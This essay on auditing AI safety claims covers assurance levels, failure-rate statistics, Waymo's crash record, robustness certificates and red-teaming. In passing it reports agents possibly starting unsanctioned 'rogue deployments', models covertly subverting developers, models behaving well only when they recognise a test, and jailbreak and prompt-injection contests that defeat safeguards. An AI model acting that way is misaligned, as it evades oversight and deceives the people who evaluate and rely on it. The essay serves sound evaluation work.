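The best arrangement for AI developers probably combines a few absolute prohibitions, severity classes for more ordinary harms, and percentage thresholds for quantities that can be added up, such as computing power. If a developer's records account for 95% of its computing power, the auditor can work out how large a model someone could have trained with the rest. For a very large company, the missing 5% might be enough to train a dangerous model, so the accountants' 5% rule of thumb could be too generous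 even for computing power.

### How sustainability auditors handle this

Sustainability auditors already check reports whose contents have no common unit. One report may include tonnes of carbon dioxide, numbers of injured workers and a description of how the company treats its suppliers. Under ISSA 5000, the new standard for this work, the auditor determines materiality for the numerical disclosures and considers it for the descriptive ones. No single threshold covers the whole report, so an error in the emissions figures need not be comparable with an error in the injury figures. An auditor of AI safety claims could likewise judge materiality separately for missed emergencies and privacy breaches.

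EU reporting rules also use "double materiality", under which a company reports both how environmental and social matters affect its finances and how it affects people and the environment. The second part is relevant to AI because an AI system could harm many people who neither buy it nor invest in its developer. An auditor who considered only investors' decisions could overlook harms that never cost the company anything.

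ISSA 5000 covers both limited and reasonable assurance, but most companies that get their sustainability reports checked have chosen limited assurance. The EU requires only limited assurance, and in February 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping a planned move to reasonable assurance. Sustainability auditing is therefore a better precedent for treating different kinds of error than for reaching high confidence. It also doesn't show how to handle a single catastrophic failure, since an injury figure that is slightly wrong is still useful to most readers.

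### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | At least several months | Several years | Continuous |
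| Access | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Some of the model's internals, training logs, safety documents and staff | All models, training data and decisions | Also tamper-evident records and short-notice visits to facilities |
| Methods | The auditor's own tests and limited red-teaming | Repeating some of the developer's tests, and checking that the tested model is the one in use | Constant monitoring, and review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections |
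| Can find | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Sloppy practices and selective reporting of test results | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and anything the company conceals | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Completely new ways to evade checks |
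| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

In setting dates for the levels after AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues assumed that companies and funders would invest in the necessary methods and security. They also estimated, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

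The levels grade confidence in the auditor's findings, not the safety of the system. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. An AAL-1 audit could find nothing wrong whether the system is safe or dangerous. Buyers who see a company advertise "we passed an AAL-3 audit" learn how thoroughly the auditor looked, but they still need to read the findings.

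Readers are still likely to mistake the assurance level for a safety grade, because most published reports at the higher levels will be favourable if companies fix problems before the auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to do this, so they mostly use favourable findings as examples.

### AALs and the accountants' levels

AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in both name and substance. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements and does too little work for it to count as an audit in some other fields.

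In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditor reports having repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. This is a positive conclusion, like an opinion with reasonable assurance. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively trying to deceive. Under ISAE 3000 a misstatement can be intentional, so an auditor giving reasonable assurance also has to consider deliberate misstatements. In this respect AAL-2 falls between limited and reasonable assurance, and AAL-3 is closer to reasonable assurance.

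An AAL-3 conclusion is meant to be highly likely to be true, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical reader would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. They borrowed the idea of AAL-4, which has no counterpart in accountancy, from the verification of arms control treaties. They suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with AI safety standards.

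Accountants choose the level of assurance separately from the subject matter, so an auditor can give reasonable assurance on one small claim. The AAL scheme instead ties higher confidence to wider scope and longer engagements. This makes sense for judging a whole company's risk, but the scheme has no obvious place for an auditor who spends two weeks with complete records and becomes almost certain that staff ran a specific test on a specific version. If AALs become common, auditors will probably need to state their confidence and scope separately.

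The levels may also be incomplete. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that existing proposals for AI audits, including the AALs, do not examine whether a company's staff understand the systems they are responsible for. For example, an auditor could confirm that staff approved every release without checking whether they understood what they approved.

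### Whether anyone has reached AAL-2

As of early December 2026, no auditor appears to have publicly claimed AAL-2 for an engagement, although Brundage and colleagues expected the level to be feasible by the middle of the year. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes plans for audit pilots at his new institute. Several recent engagements have some features of AAL-2.

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than individual products, which goes beyond AAL-1. But the assessment window was only one month, and METR states that it did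 not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made them highly robust. More access would have made METR more confident in this finding, but would not have made the finding more reassuring.

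Longer engagements began in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to that of employees, and that METR would publish the results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access.

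Four months is long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo's scope is narrower. Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. An AAL-2 auditor would also examine the company's governance, security and general risk management.

One of Apollo's four claims is that models have not attempted such subversion during internal use. A single real attempt would be material, because it would make the claim false. Being confident that there were none is much harder, because the absence of recorded attempts is weak evidence unless the monitoring would have caught one. Apollo will therefore also assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

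## What test results show about failure rates

Suppose version 3.2 of the medical chatbot misses none of 1,000 simulated emergencies. An auditor can confirm that result with high confidence. But the hospital wants to know how often the chatbot will miss emergencies among real patients, which the auditor can only infer from the sample.

### Sampling invoices and sampling answers

Financial auditors also rely on samples. If a company issued 10,000 invoices last year, the auditor can draw 300 at random and compare each one with the order and the delivery record. If all 300 are correct, the auditor can be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the 10,000 are wrong. The ledger is fixed, so an invoice that was correct in March is still correct in June. Each invoice also shows its amount, so the auditor can check the largest ones first.

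An auditor can't draw a random sample from a chatbot's future conversations, because nobody has a list of what patients will type next month. The same question may also get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. And a message that leads to a dangerous answer may look just like a harmless message, so the auditor can't begin with the most serious cases.

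A claim about the past is easier to check than one about the future. If the developer kept every conversation from September, the auditor can sample them like invoices and estimate how often the chatbot failed that month. The estimate comes too late to protect September's patients, and it applies to October only if the patients and the chatbot stay much the same.

### The bound when nothing fails

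If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing all 1,000 trials would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so an auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can safely reject a rate that high.

For 95% confidence, the auditor rejects every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is:

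> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,000 |
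| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

A thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To claim a rate below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a service used a billion times a day could fail 1,000 times daily.

The bound is higher if the auditor sees any failures. The developer's claim allowed 10 misses in 1,000 simulated emergencies. A chatbot with exactly 10 misses would pass, but its true miss rate could be as high as 1.7%. For the auditor to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the chatbot could miss no more than four.

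The 95% describes the method, so the chance that the conclusion is wrong for this particular chatbot also depends, as with audit risk, on how good the auditor had reason to think the chatbot was before the test.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the system stays the same, and that the graders recognise every failure. An AI test can easily violate all four assumptions.

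Trials are not independent if the same weakness determines many of their results. Suppose the 1,000 simulated emergencies are 100 cases, each worded in ten ways, and the chatbot gets either all ten versions of a case right or all ten wrong. The auditor then has only 100 independent trials, which support an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate rather than 0.3%.

AI models' failures cluster on the same tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models each tried 2,876 tasks three times. Every model failed all three times on 461 of them, or 16%. If each try had independently had a 70% chance of failing, all 24 tries would have failed on fewer than one task, on average. An auditor who uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes may therefore catch fewer than expected.

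Even a very large test can leave out part of real use. If 2% of patients describe their symptoms in a way that no simulated patient does, the chatbot could fail all of them and still pass every trial. Its true failure rate would be at least 2%, almost seven times the bound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar point about AI models in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, who search for inputs that cause failures instead of sending typical ones.

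If the developer changes the chatbot, the auditor can't simply carry the old trials over. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage the new fault could do. When the developer fixes a failure the auditor found, the count of clean trials therefore starts again from zero, unless someone can show that the fix affected nothing else.

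Finally, graders may overlook failures. If the doctors who grade the chatbot's replies notice only half of its mistakes, 1,000 trials with no observed failures support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.6%, instead of below 0.3%. Grading also limits the size of a test. At two minutes a conversation, doctors would need 100,000 hours to grade 3 million. A model could grade them much faster, but it might make the same mistakes as the chatbot and so miss them.

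### Why very low failure rates are so hard to show

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even if a system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

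They calculated what an observer could conclude from testing alone, with no earlier knowledge of the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without one is:

> t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give only even odds that the software will run another 1,000 without failing. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion, which would take about 114,000 years.

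Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in a different way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

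Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception: testing may be able to show very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs in real life but can be tested on them quickly. With one input a month in use and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing shrinks to 16 days. They thought this would help little with flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

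Chatbots are closer to this exception. A developer can run thousands of copies at once and get through 3 million conversations quickly. It is harder to write 3 million different, realistic conversations and judge the replies.

### What earlier evidence could add

Testers always know something about how a product was made. An auditor may know that the developer has a good record, or that the design is simple and has changed little. This knowledge can justify more confidence than the test results alone would.

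For very low failure rates, confidence would have to come almost entirely from what an observer believed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only 1,000. That observer must already believe the odds are close to even before the test begins.

A developer's record rarely justifies such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After nine successes, this is 10/11, or about 91%. The record is also relevant only if the new product is similar enough to the old ones, which is hard to judge. This problem seems especially serious for frontier models, which developers value largely because they can do things earlier models could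 not.

Safety standards have taken account of these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Engineers can also avoid depending on such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs to be safer than that needs other protection besides the software. A hospital could apply the same principle by having a nurse review the chatbot's advice.

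### What Waymo's record shows

Driverless cars are the best example of an AI system with a long public operating record. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the bound for clean trials, counting each mile as a trial, and found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

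Showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries take much less driving to measure because they are much more common than deaths. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries, and 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement.

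Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. At the 2013 human rate, there would be about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars had been involved in one, the upper bound on their death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatalities.

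For injuries, the evidence is strong:

| Claim about Waymo's cars | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| They have fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same areas | Yes. They had 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers |
| They have fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths | Yes. They had about 3, against about 58 expected of human drivers |
| They have fewer fatal crashes | Not yet, because such crashes are too rare |
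| They are safer on freeways or in snow | No. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities get little snow |
| The newest software is as safe as this record | Not directly, because the figures combine many software versions |
| They are safe enough | Crash rates alone can't settle this |

Waymo says it uses a separate safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) to decide before release whether a version is safe enough. The figures for human drivers also include people who were drunk or distracted, so beating those figures does not show that the cars drive as well as a careful person.

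An outside study broadly supports Waymo's own findings. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared these with police records of human drivers' crashes. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The researchers still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage.

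Waymo's results for individual cities show how little a small sample can establish. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate of about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the Austin result.

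Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not gather this much evidence before release. Waymo gathered it by running a taxi service while the public shared the risk. An auditor could use such a record to decide whether to renew a favourable opinion, but the record would not have existed when the auditor gave the first opinion.

Their calculation has also drawn criticism for considering only a car's mileage. A researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that nobody would build a driverless car without many precautions, so it is more useful to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. This approach is more realistic, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

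Waymo's record is useful because crashes are usually obvious, the law requires companies to report them, and there are good figures for human drivers to compare them with. Most other AI systems lack these conditions. For example, if a patient follows bad advice from a chatbot and gets sicker at home, the harm may never be recorded.

### Getting it right every time

Average accuracy can also hide how often a system fails people who rely on it repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four closely related questions.

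The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They got at least one answer right in every family of questions. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a family, the five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, independently, gets four in a row right about 89% of the time and 100 in a row only 5% of the time. The lower score shows how a 3% error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right, such as a user whose AI agent has to complete 100 steps without a mistake. It doesn't necessarily reveal a separate defect.

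The exam does not measure how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions on which a failure would be surprising. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, so a hospital whose chatbot handles only text should not expect the same error rate. An auditor could still borrow the design by asking about the same emergency in four ways and counting the chatbot as successful only if it gets all four right. This would show whether its advice depends on how a patient words the question.

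### Models that recognise tests

Unlike aircraft software, some AI models can tell, or at least guess, that they are being tested, and they may then behave differently. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models changing their behaviour to pass. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

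These are expert judgements rather than measured rates, but the effect on the statistics could be severe. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 1,000 clean trials, only 100 then contain any information about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in those situations rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound, however many the auditor runs.

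In practice, the auditor doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, and so can't reliably correct the bound. Running more tests of the same kind makes the result look more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

The problem affects some claims more than others. There is no obvious reason a model would miss heart attacks only when real patients describe them, so a test of medical knowledge may still be informative. Tests are much less reliable for a claim that a model never tries to deceive its developer, because a model inclined to deceive would have a reason to behave well during the test.

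Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, said that evaluations remain among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing so to pursue long-term goals.

An auditor can also look for signs of the problem by comparing test results with a random sample of real conversations. If the chatbot misses 0.1% of emergencies in tests but 2% of similar cases in the hospital's records, the tests are a poor guide to its real failure rate, whether because the model recognised the tests or because the simulated patients were too easy. For failures as rare as one in a million, however, the auditor would need millions of real conversations.

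## Claims of robustness against attack

A system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when its inputs change, but a developer that calls its medical chatbot "robust" could have different changes in mind:

| Kind of claim | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | Spelling mistakes and slang rarely change the chatbot's advice | Tests on a random sample of realistic messages |
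| Bounded changes | Changing up to three characters in a particular message never changes the advice | A proof, or a check of every possible change |
| Adaptive attack | People who study the safeguards and keep trying cannot obtain another patient's records | Attempts by skilled attackers |

### Why random tests reveal little about attackers

Suppose one message in a million makes the chatbot reveal another patient's record. An auditor who sends 1,000 random messages has about a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, and few ordinary patients will trigger it. But an attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly. The danger from attackers depends on how hard such a message is to find, which the average failure rate doesn't measure.

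FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit, tested four leading models in July 2026 for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as methods that bypass a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), 1,000 randomly assembled attacks yielded 18 universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another 500 attacks, assembled with expert guidance, yielded 231.

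A low average success rate for attacks can also hide how many tasks are vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that AI agents would read. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer didn't reveal this. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5. But at least one attempt succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, so the average could understate the risk to a company that used the model for one of those 13 tasks.

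### Proving resistance to small changes

An attacker can often make an image classifier, a system that labels pictures, give the wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to rule this out within a stated limit. Their method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel, with standard deviation σ.
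2. Let the classifier label each copy. The most common label wins the vote.
3. From the votes, calculate p, a lower bound on the share the winning label would get among all possible noisy copies.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius:

> radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 99% of values lie below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No change smaller than this can alter the result of the vote.

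The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one value from 0 to 1 or shift 100 values by 0.1 each.

The proof works because changing the picture by a distance d moves all the noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of size 1 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, so the label still wins. A change of size 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, and the label might lose.

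The proof does not depend on the classifier's internal structure, so it also works for large neural networks. As of 2019, methods that analysed a network exactly had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes).

The auditor still has to estimate p from a sample. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, they need 688 noisy copies that all get the same label, or more if some differ. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier with σ = 0.5 labelled 57% of pictures correctly. The label was both correct and certified to a radius of at least 1 for 37% of pictures. More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate.

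For a classifier that looks for skin cancer, an auditor could sign this:

> With 99.9% confidence, version 2 of the smoothed classifier, with σ = 0.5, gives the label "melanoma" to every picture within a distance of 1.16 from picture 17.

This guarantee is strong but narrow. It covers every change within the radius, including changes no attacker has thought of yet. But the label may be wrong, in which case the certificate shows only that the system would give the same wrong label throughout the radius. Each certificate also covers only one picture, so picture 18 needs its own. The guarantee applies only if the hospital uses the voting procedure, because the original classifier has no such protection. If the hospital uses fewer noisy copies to save time, an attacker may be able to make the vote so close that the system declines to answer.

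The certificate also doesn't cover many harmless-looking changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Raising each by 0.01 makes the picture very slightly brighter, but the change has size 3.9, far outside the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, and results showing limits on what smoothing can achieve.

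### Guarantees for language models

This method doesn't apply directly to text because you can't add a small amount of normally distributed noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes randomly removing parts of the text instead. An earlier method, SmoothLLM, randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses.

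SmoothLLM's certificate depends on the assumption that an attack stops working once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds in practice, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. The paper assumes only that an attack fails with at least a certain probability after that many changes, and researchers can estimate this probability from known attacks. This is more realistic, but an auditor who relied on the estimate would be assuming that future attacks resemble past ones.

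*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a general theoretical analysis of smoothing defences, and a defence that works even on models whose internals are secret. But an attacker can send a chatbot a completely new message instead of making small changes to an existing one. An auditor might be able to certify that altering a few characters will not defeat a safeguard, but not that nobody can persuade the chatbot to reveal a record. The main evidence for that second claim is the results of tests in which people try to do so.

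### Published defences under stronger attack

How much a robustness test shows depends heavily on the quality of the attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences for language models, including special instructions to the model, extra training, input or output filters, and hidden checks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones.

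Nasr and colleagues instead assumed that attackers know how a defence works, adapt to it and have plenty of computing power. They tested the defences with automated methods and a public contest with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, over 90% of attacks succeeded. Against one defence, only 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. On a selected set of tasks and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

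The study didn't limit the attackers' resources, so it shows that these defences can fail but not what resources an attacker needs to defeat them. It also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. A near-zero attack success rate means little to an auditor unless the report explains how hard the attackers tried and whether they adapted to the defence.

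### Red-teaming as audit evidence

Red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, have become very large. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest to make AI agents break their rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered a bounty to testers who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions.

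| Exercise | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | Over 62,000 successes. For most models, ten queries were enough to produce nearly every targeted violation |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models | 8,648 successes, with at least one against every model |
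| Cunningham and colleagues | Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on one system | One serious flaw, but no method that answered all eight questions in enough detail |
| *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* | 1,500 attacks on each of four models | 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |

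The success rates depend on the rules of each exercise. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole earlier conversation and told them which harmful action to aim for, information real attackers would rarely have. But attackers had only one turn, so they couldn't respond to what the agent did. The researchers warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use.

An auditor may learn more from the pattern of successes over time. In that contest, successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas, so they would probably have found more in a longer contest. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an auditor of one model should try attacks that have defeated others.

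These results also go out of date. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers reran the contest several times up to August 2026.

### "Cannot be bypassed" and "no bypass was found"

A developer would like the auditor to sign this:

> Nobody can bypass the chatbot's safeguards.

Red-teaming can prove this false but never true. If the testers fail, the auditor can sign something like this:

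> Forty paid testers spent 1,700 hours in November 2026 trying to bypass the safeguards of version 3.2. They could use the chatbot as a patient would but could not inspect its filters. None obtained another patient's record.

A statement limited to what a test found can remain true even when a broader claim of robustness proves false. In tests of an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, bounty hunters made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

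Even if the limited statement is true, similar testers could still find a universal jailbreak. If such testers found them at random and at a constant rate, 1,736 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 580 hours. At that rate, 100 testers working in parallel would find one in about six hours on average.

FAR.AI states the effort of an attack in dollars. Using its own tools, it found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278. It found none for the other two models, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. FAR.AI says this result does not certify those two models as secure, because its tests left out more complex and expensive attacks. It also published a minimal standard for safeguards, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that failing the standard is much more informative than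 meeting it. An auditor could reasonably give an adverse conclusion to a developer that claimed strong safeguards and failed the standard, but a pass alone would not justify a favourable conclusion.

The effort needed to break a safeguard is a useful measure of robustness because safeguards can improve a lot without becoming unbreakable. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken every system they tried.

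### How security evaluators describe the attacker

Security evaluators have long written their conclusions with a particular attacker in mind. In a penetration test, a client hires testers to break into its systems, and they normally report which systems they attacked, what access they had and how long they spent. They don't claim that the systems are impossible to break into.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, specifies the assumed attacker as part of the result. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines five categories of "attack potential": Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it requires.

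Evaluators don't have to test for attacks beyond the chosen category. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit "residual vulnerabilities". In an example from FMV, the body's parent agency, an evaluator who assesses resistance to Basic attackers needs to report only the residual vulnerabilities that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit. A buyer who expects more capable attackers therefore needs a product evaluated at a higher level.

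An auditor of AI safeguards could borrow this format and report, for example, that a chatbot resists a skilled person who works alone for a week. But the auditor has to judge how hard an attack would be, and experts can misjudge this. In 2025, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

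AI is also making skilled attacks cheaper. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that repeatedly attacks its other models to train them to resist. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the better one. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. The network had no security staff to respond, so a real company might do better. Still, a rating that assumes expert attackers are rare and expensive could become outdated within months, even if the product doesn't change. Auditors should therefore state which AI tools the testers used, how much they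 spent on them, and how many hours they worked.

### What counts as a bypass

An auditor's report also has to define what counts as a successful attack. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and published screenshots. Anthropic replied that he had only got the model past its own refusals, and that the separate filters against the most dangerous uses still worked. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The screenshots might have refuted a claim that the model never discusses explosives, but they were much weaker evidence against the claim that the filters block serious help with weapons.

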